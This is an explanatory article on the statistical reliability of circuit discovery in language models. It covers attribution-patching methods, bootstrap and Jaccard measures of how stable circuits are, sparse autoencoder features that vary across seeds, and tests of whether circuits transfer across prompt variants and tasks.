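A circuit can outperform every random circuit of its size and still be only one of many that the same procedure could have found. Another 100 prompts, or a different way of averaging the scores, might have produced quite a different list of connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much circuits vary with such choices. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Such an estimate needs a margin of error, which papers on circuits seldom give.

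### From one score to a circuit

The search starts with a score for one edge, meaning a connection between two components, on one pair of prompts. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ its counterfactual, a_e(x) the activation that edge e carries, and m the metric, such as the logit difference. The score is the change in the metric when that edge alone carries its counterfactual activation:

S(e, x, x′) = m(x, with a_e(x) replaced by a_e(x′)) − m(x)

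If patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.1, the edge's score is −0.4. Many papers reverse the sign, which doesn't change a ranking by absolute value.

For a given pair of prompts this number is exact. But a claim about IOI concerns a whole population of prompts, so the quantity of interest is μ(e), the average of S(e, x, x′) over that population. Researchers estimate it by averaging over the n pairs they have:

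Ŝ(e) = (1/n) × Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A selection rule then turns these averages into a circuit, for example by keeping the 20 edges with the largest absolute scores. If the edges ranked 20th and 21st score 0.051 and 0.050, a slightly different sample could swap their ranks and change which one is included in the circuit. Many methods also delete edges that no longer connect to anything, so losing one edge can remove several more.

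### Exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG

Exact scores take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the three inputs to each attention head count separately, and Méloux and colleagues estimate that scoring takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million passes for 1,000 prompts.

EAP avoids this by assuming that the metric changes in a straight line as the activation changes:

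EAP(e) = (a_e(x′) − a_e(x)) · ∂m/∂a_e, with the gradient taken at x

The gradient measures how fast the metric responds to a small change in the activation, and the formula multiplies it by the size of the actual change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) showed that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

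The straight-line assumption fails when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 and would probably leave it out.

EAP-IG takes the gradient at K points on the way from one prompt to the other and averages them:

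EAP-IG(e) = (a_e(x′) − a_e(x)) · (1/K) × Σ ∂m/∂a_e, taken at x + (k/K)(x′ − x) for k = 0, …, K − 1

Here x and x′ are the prompts' token embeddings, because words can't be mixed. If the activation in the example moves evenly from 2 to 0 and K is 5, the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8, which is much closer to −1.

EAP-IG with one step (K = 1) is the same as EAP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, tested between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one task, while larger numbers gave similar, high faithfulness on all three. The paper chose five steps. It also found that EAP-IG's scores do not closely match the exact scores, even when the circuits are faithful.

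The name EAP-IG covers more than one method. The version above interpolates between the inputs, while another interpolates directly between the clean and counterfactual activations. A related method that takes less compute averages the gradients at the two endpoints only. Anyone repeating a study that used EAP-IG needs to know which of these it used.

### The bootstrap

The ideal way to see how much a circuit depends on the sample would be to collect many new samples. The bootstrap imitates this with the data already at hand:

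1. From the n prompt pairs, draw n at random with replacement. Some pairs will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Run the whole search on this new dataset, including the selection step, with the settings unchanged.
3. Repeat until there are 100 circuits.
4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs), and report the average and the spread.
5. Report how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and how much that varies.

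Suppose two of these circuits have 20 edges each and share 14. Their union contains 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 edges, so the index is 14/26 = 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of edges each circuit shares with the other, because the union includes the six unshared edges from both circuits. To reach 0.8, they would have to share at least 18 edges.

The index also penalises differences in size. A 10-edge circuit that lies inside a 20-edge one scores only 0.5. Chance overlap affects the score much less, since two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would have an expected score of about 0.0003.

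The 4,950 values are not independent, because each circuit contributes to 99 of them. A margin of error that treats them as independent will be far too narrow. The bootstrap also only resamples prompts already in the dataset, so it can't show what would happen with kinds of sentences the dataset lacks.

### How much circuits vary with the data

Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose a verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. In greater-than, it has to complete a date range with a later year. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

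The first measurements used exact scores, which were feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance differs from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly, and the approximation adds noise.

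An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the scores for single prompts are noisy. If an edge has a mean score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.005, or a tenth of the mean. This error is small enough to show that the edge matters, but it is five times the gap between the edges in 20th and 21st place in the earlier example. Over 10,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.0005, and the ranking of those two edges would usually be correct.

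They measured how much the circuits themselves changed across 100 bootstrap samples, new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Circuit error, bootstrap | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
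| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

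The mean Jaccard index was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 on new datasets and 0.80 under paraphrase. One of the eight bootstrap scores was a perfect 1, for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit consisted of a single edge. The other seven average 0.50.

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. Another possible reason is that a bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts than a new dataset of the same size. But the circuits also seem to have differed in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets, a much bigger difference than resampling alone should cause. The three averages therefore don't cleanly compare three kinds of variation.

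Some of these circuits also don't reproduce the model's behaviour well. A circuit that doesn't match the model on two thirds of prompts doesn't explain the behaviour, so it is hardly surprising if another sample gives a different circuit. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on about 79% of prompts and still had an average overlap of only 0.33 to 0.42.

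### How much circuits vary with the settings

The same study kept the data fixed and changed the scoring method, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement activations. This gave seven circuits per task, which Méloux and colleagues compared with the median circuit of the seven. One of the seven settings in Llama Instruct used EAP-IG on the inputs, took the median score over prompts, and patched in counterfactual activations:

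| | Greater-than | IOI | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit error | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Number of edges | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Jaccard index with the median circuit | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.840 |

The same setting therefore produced the median circuit on one task and a very different circuit on greater-than. The median circuit for greater-than came from summing the scores and replacing activations with their averages. It had 28 edges, so an index of 0.086 means that the two circuits shared only three. Their errors were nearly identical, at 0.20 and 0.19.

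Changing only the replacement activations had a milder effect. The resulting circuit had 16 edges and an index of 0.571, which is 16/28, so all of its edges were in the median circuit. Two circuits of equal size that disagree on more than a quarter of their edges can also have an index of about 0.57. Reporting the circuit sizes and the number of shared edges distinguishes the two cases.

The clearest case is the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Interpolating between activations instead of inputs produced a 5-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the 20-edge median circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.042. Both circuits were wrong on about a tenth of prompts.

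In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues created the counterfactual by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2. Weak and strong noise arguably test different things, since the edges that respond to a small disturbance need not be the ones that respond to a large one. Méloux and colleagues recommend trying a range of amplitudes, because results from a single amplitude can't show whether the circuit is specific to it.

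*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings on a much larger scale, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. It combined options for seven kinds of choice for IOI in GPT-2 small, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of these circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14 and a median of 0.04. However, the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't score above 0.001 against a 10,000-edge one.

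Mahale also asked whether an auditor would draw the same conclusion from each circuit, because European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. He reduced each circuit to a short statement about its size and whether it lies mostly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric lowered this to 59%, more than fixing any other choice did. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference, so the researcher's choices mattered far more than the sample in this study.

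When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by layer, the disagreement fell to 27%, versus 38% for random circuits. This comparison is a fairer measure of how much the explanation changes, but 27% is still high for a document meant to describe how a system works.

### A minimum of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and warn readers that the structure may not be reliable if the index is lower. They describe the 0.8 threshold as a tentative suggestion that the field needs to discuss.

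Of the eight combinations in their bootstrap table, only the one-edge circuit passes the threshold. This shows why a threshold on the index makes sense only alongside the circuit's size and faithfulness. The easiest ways to get a stable circuit are to pick one dominant edge or keep nearly the whole model, and a biased method can also be stable by making the same mistake on every sample.

The study is also limited to EAP and its relatives, and to three tasks with simple rules. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to have similar problems, since these also average noisy scores and then apply a cut-off, but they did not test this. Their index also counts all edges equally. If every version of a circuit has the same ten vital edges plus ten marginal ones that no other version has, any two versions score 10/30 = 0.33, and the score does not show that the vital edges are stable.

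Their own data show signs of such a core. They varied many settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Reporting how often each edge appears would give readers much more information than reporting a single average.

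*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one graph of a model's features under several threshold settings and sorts the edges by how often they remain. Edges present every time form the core, those present at least half the time are contingent, and the rest are noise. Some settings have to be strict about components and lenient about edges, and others the reverse, because if each pruned graph contained the previous one, the core would just be the smallest graph.

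On 50 short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the core kept about 81% of the total edge weight. Patching the core's components moved the output 57% as far towards another prompt's answer as patching the components from all versions together. Patching an equal number of random components moved it 20% as far. However, the best single threshold for each prompt kept more weight than the core on 44 of the 50 prompts. Being in the core means only that an edge survives these thresholds, and a different scoring method could still remove it.

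*Certified Circuits* repeats the search on many randomly altered versions of the dataset and uses the results to prove that the decision to include a component would not change under a limited number of edits to the data. Some entrants to the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task used the bootstrap to choose which edges to include.

### Noise, or several circuits that work

Two circuits from the same model can differ because the scores are noisy, in which case enough data would make them converge. They can also differ because both explain the behaviour equally well, like the tied circuits in the dead salmon paper's small example. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and no amount of data would favour one circuit over the other. Méloux and colleagues stress that they measured instability, which is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

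In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits inside the network computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends this to pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

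Other work suggests that some of the instability is ordinary noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of it to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG gives each step equal weight, even if the activation barely moves in four steps and jumps in the fifth. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

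CEAP(e) = Σ (change in a_e during step k) · ∂m/∂a_e, taken at the start of step k

The CEAP paper proves that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the output, while EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact in more complicated ways. The paper also compares the circuits found with four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness.

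Wu and colleagues also explain why faithfulness can vary so much between prompts. On one prompt, the error in faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. Such large values mostly occur when the full model hardly responds to the change of prompt, because calculating faithfulness involves dividing by that response. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the gap is only 0.2. Reporting the gap before division would show that it is small.

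To tell whether circuits differ because of noise or because several are valid, a researcher can repeat the search with more prompts. If the overlap between circuits climbs towards 1, the differences were noise. If it levels off below 1, the researcher can run the competing circuits on the same new prompts and see whether they do equally well. This works best with one sentence template at a time, because Wu and colleagues found that a model can use different circuits for different templates.

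In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, and they extracted the circuits using words of different frequencies. When they repeated the search with equally common words, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest.

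The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same thing. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges found for only one frequency rarely recurred when the search was repeated. Adding them to the edges common to all frequencies helped on other words nearly as much as on the words used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. But in the largest model, circuits found on common words got only 72% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words got 92% on common words.

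Mahale argues that his circuits are not interchangeable, because pairs of them agreed barely more than chance on which prompts they got right (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). But his smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give, so they weren't doing the task at all. His largest were right 95% of the time and differed mainly in their rare mistakes. Neither result is much evidence about whether two working circuits do the task in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed and nearly always compared circuits with at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Their result is therefore better evidence about working circuits, though Mahale's is a better guide to what researchers with different habits would report.

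### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoder training starts from random weights, so a different random seed might lead to a different dictionary of features. An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, and compared their features one by one. Because the features have no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two autoencoders' features. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity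 of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared across seeds in Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features, was more stable. This may explain the earlier, more encouraging results, which came from smaller autoencoders of that type.

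Features without a match in the other autoencoder were harder to explain on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for a concept therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

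Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, because the 2026 study used a different model, layer and dictionary size, and matched features by decoder direction alone.

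Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments. Across seeds, they lay in nearly the same region of activation space. Different seeds can produce different directions within that region, much as two people can draw differently rotated axes on the same sheet of paper, so the individual features don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

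With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which looks more like non-identifiability than noise. Changing the type of autoencoder lowered the share to 0.3%, but also reduced the variance explained by the reconstruction from 89% to 83%.

The stability of features across seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which the automatic descriptions that Heap and colleagues tested did not do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. They also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary autoencoders, but making them requires several full training runs.

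## Testing a circuit on other prompts and other tasks

A bootstrap redraws prompts from a single dataset, so it doesn't test whether a circuit covers only one way of wording the task, or whether it consists of parts that the model needs for almost everything it does. Researchers can check the first within one model by running the circuit on other versions of its task, and the second by removing the circuit while the same model does a different task.

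### Other wordings of the same task

Early evidence on whether a circuit still works when the prompt's wording changes is mixed. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues (2024) tried the IOI circuit on altered prompts and found that the model reused it with some extra input connections. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 for individual prompts about subject-verb agreement, then swapped the circuits between prompts. On the fragment "The teachers the parent", the difference in probability between the two verb forms was 0.12 in the full model. With the circuit from a sentence about senators watching television, it was −0.22, so the other verb form became more likely.

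Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this systematically in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared only variants that differ in one respect. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads a list like "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains.

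For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from its own variant and 200 from each variant they compared it with. The shortfall when a circuit moves from variant i to variant j is

shortfall(i → j) = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

Some of the shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two samples with replacement from the variant's 200 test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded both variants' floors.

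Some models could not do some of the tasks, which left 136 pairs of variants to test. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of these pairs.

| Task | What varied | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Number and order of names, an extra clause, active or passive, names or letters | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Number of items, position of the right one, punctuation, box labels | 28 | 70 | 3 |
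| Addition | Number of terms, symbols or words, phrasing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | Length of the pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the failures are large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, while the circuit for last-item questions scored 0.93. The failures in addition hardly matter, because every circuit scored at least 0.90 on every variant it was tried on and none fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than about 0.03. Two of the five addition pairs still count as one-way failures because the noise floors were just as small.

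The noise floor also omits variation from the search, because it holds the circuit fixed and varies only the test prompts. In the bootstrap studies, a new sample could produce quite a different circuit. A fairer floor would compare how well two circuits perform when they come from separate searches on the same variant.

A one-way failure can also mean that one of the circuits is worse. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts that mention the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored 0.59 on its own variant and 0.52 when the names came in the other order. This small drop counts as a failure only because the other variant's circuit scored 0.85. But when Rai and colleagues repeated the search with exact patching instead of EAP-IG, the first circuit did transfer badly, scoring 0.87 on its own variant and 0.54 on the other.

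### Names and letters

The pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because a single weak circuit can't explain them. One such pair failed in all three models. It consisted of ordinary IOI prompts and prompts like "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", where the answer is "Y".

| Model | Letter prompts: own circuit | Letter prompts: names circuit | Name prompts: own circuit | Name prompts: letters circuit |
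| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

All six shortfalls exceed the noise floors, which were below 0.06 for these pairs. Exact patching in GPT-2 small gave a similar result. The borrowed circuits scored 0.62 and 0.65, while the right ones scored 0.90 and 0.94.

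The transferred circuits still recovered more than half of the model's performance, so the two mechanisms probably share some steps. They may differ because the word "Person" comes before every letter, including the answer, which lets the model look up what followed "Person" earlier. This is a guess, since transfer scores don't show what the differing connections do. The scores are enough to conclude that "the IOI circuit" is too broad a name for a circuit found on sentences with ordinary names.

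Comparing two circuits' connections without running the circuits would have been a poor way to tell whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts scored only 0.58.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for words of different frequency looked different but mostly worked on each other's prompts. Their tests might have been unable to detect a real difference, so they trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. One cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other means it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different parts,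 and the tests detected the difference.

They also warn against a common shortcut in scoring circuits, which is to keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, not just those the search selected. The shortcut raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A transfer test that uses it could therefore pass a circuit that would fail with only the selected connections.

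### Grouping prompts before naming the task

The usual search averages each connection's score over all prompts, so it returns one circuit even if the model uses different circuits for different prompts. To demonstrate this, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found using an equal mix of both tasks' prompts, scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit.

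Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. It was mostly two circuits combined, and its faithfulness did not show this. With plain EAP, the effect appeared in seven of nine pairs of tasks.

Their alternative is to sort the prompts before searching for a circuit:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
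2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of high-scoring connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets.
4. Search for a circuit in each group, and check which prompts it is faithful on.

Only then does the researcher read the prompts in each group and decide what to call their task.

When the algorithm grouped prompts from mixtures of tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from a single task, although the algorithm had no access to the labels. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, it put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

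Prompts with different wording may produce different scores without needing different mechanisms, so it is more informative to test whether each group's circuit works only on one variant. This was clearly true for four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to make, because it typically chose ten when there were only two or three variants. For now, the method can suggest where a task might need splitting, but a transfer test still has to confirm the split.

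Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They start from the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards, identifying which earlier outputs made each attention head attend where it did. This takes one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt. The IOI circuits fell into clear clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended mostly on the order of the names, which fits the result with exact patching above. In Pythia-160M, they depended mostly on smaller changes in wording.

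Heads also received different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues compared IOI prompts in four languages, the model mostly used the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The same heads can therefore pass different information to each other on different prompts.

### Is the circuit particular to its task?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied this with six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

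Their circuits are sets of components without specific connections. For each of 1,000 prompts, they used EAP-IG to find the 10% of components that mattered most. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with the individual neurons inside the MLPs, and then computed three measures:

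- Reuse is the share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. High reuse means that the circuit is consistent from prompt to prompt.
- Necessity is (accuracy after removing a random set − accuracy after removing the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.
- The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing each of the other tasks' circuits.

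Suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Its accuracy falls to 70% without a random set of components, to 25% without the addition circuit, and to 30% on average without one of the other circuits. Necessity is then (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.5. Accuracy drops by 65 points without the addition circuit and by an average of 60 points without one of the others, so the specificity gap is 65 − 60 = 5 points.

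| | Whole components | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were therefore consistent across prompts, but removing a task's own circuit did barely more damage than removing another task's. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. These results come from setting activations to zero. Replacing activations with averages gave similar gaps in damage, 1.6 points for the component circuits and 36.1 points for the neuron circuits.

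The necessity formula includes a random set of components because removing any large part of a model lowers its accuracy. Li and Subramani drew this set from outside the circuit and gave it the same number of components of each type, so a circuit of ten heads and five MLP blocks would be compared with ten other heads and five other MLP blocks. This is a sensible control, but their figures suggest that an exact match was often impossible for whole components. The addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and about 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The necessity scores for components may therefore partly reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads.

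The specificity gap doesn't involve the random set but has a related problem. GPT-2 small could not do IOI without its MLPs, and these larger models probably depend on theirs just as much. If every task's circuit contains most of the MLP blocks, removing any circuit will ruin most tasks, and the gap will be close to zero. This supports Li and Subramani's conclusion that whole components are too coarse to isolate one task, but it doesn't show that the tasks use the MLP blocks in the same way.

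A better test is to remove only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. The test used stricter circuits, containing only components that mattered on every prompt. Addition was the only task with clearly specific components. When they were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components lowered accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

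A model can reuse some of its processing across prompts even when few neurons recur. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis of Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders and got results similar to those for neurons. For IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name over 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over prompts would favour the template features and miss the ones that select the name.

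### Two methods on one task

Li and Subramani also repeated all their experiments with relevance patching (RelP), which scores components much as EAP does but changes how the gradient passes back through the model. The specificity gap was again much smaller for components (5.4 points) than for neurons (26.8 points). But the two methods found very different circuits. On the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

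The two methods' scores for the same prompt were only weakly correlated (0.36) even before the cut-off was applied, so the cut-off is not the only reason their results differ. EAP-IG also selected more components from early layers than the other method did, so a claim that a task "happens early" could depend on the method.

Circuits from different papers are hard to compare when the papers used different methods. If one paper reports an IOI circuit found with EAP-IG and another reports an addition circuit found with RelP, the circuits would probably have little in common even if the model solved both tasks with the same parts. A researcher should run both methods on at least one of the tasks before attributing the difference to the tasks. If the two methods' IOI circuits differ as much as the original IOI and addition circuits did, the original comparison is not evidence that the model uses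 different parts for addition.

High overlap can also be misleading. Any two sets of 24 MLP blocks out of 26 share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 22/26 = 0.85. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG produced identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic, but this does not show that the models pick names and evaluate logical expressions in the same way.

### Shared parts that do the same job

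However, overlap is not necessarily an error. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 attention heads in either circuit, 25 were in both.

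The heads also seemed to play similar roles in both tasks. Some detect a repeated word, and this determines which word the later heads copy to the output. The model should ignore the repeated name in IOI but copy the colour of the repeated object in the colour task, where three other heads pass on that information in place of the S-Inhibition Heads.

On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads were active in this task too, but spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. They adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Heads in later layers changed as the account of IOI predicted. This result is much stronger evidence than the overlap, because they used knowledge of one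 task's circuit to improve the model's performance on another.

The circuits that Merullo and colleagues compared contained only attention heads, so the overlap can't come from MLP blocks that every task needs. Not all circuits overlap this much, either. They report that the published greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Still, they ran one search per task in a single model, and they describe the repair as a proof of concept.

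Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. Their own data contain examples of general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads were in all six tasks' circuits. One of the heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended to the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. Li and Subramani did not work out what the MLP blocks do. They accept that a model may develop reusable parts that help it handle new tasks.

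Removing a shared part while the model does an unrelated task would help to show whether the part belongs to a shared algorithm. If the model also fails the unrelated task, it may just always need that part. If it can still do the unrelated task, and changing the part affects both of the original tasks as predicted, a shared algorithm becomes much more plausible.

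## Testing a finding on other models

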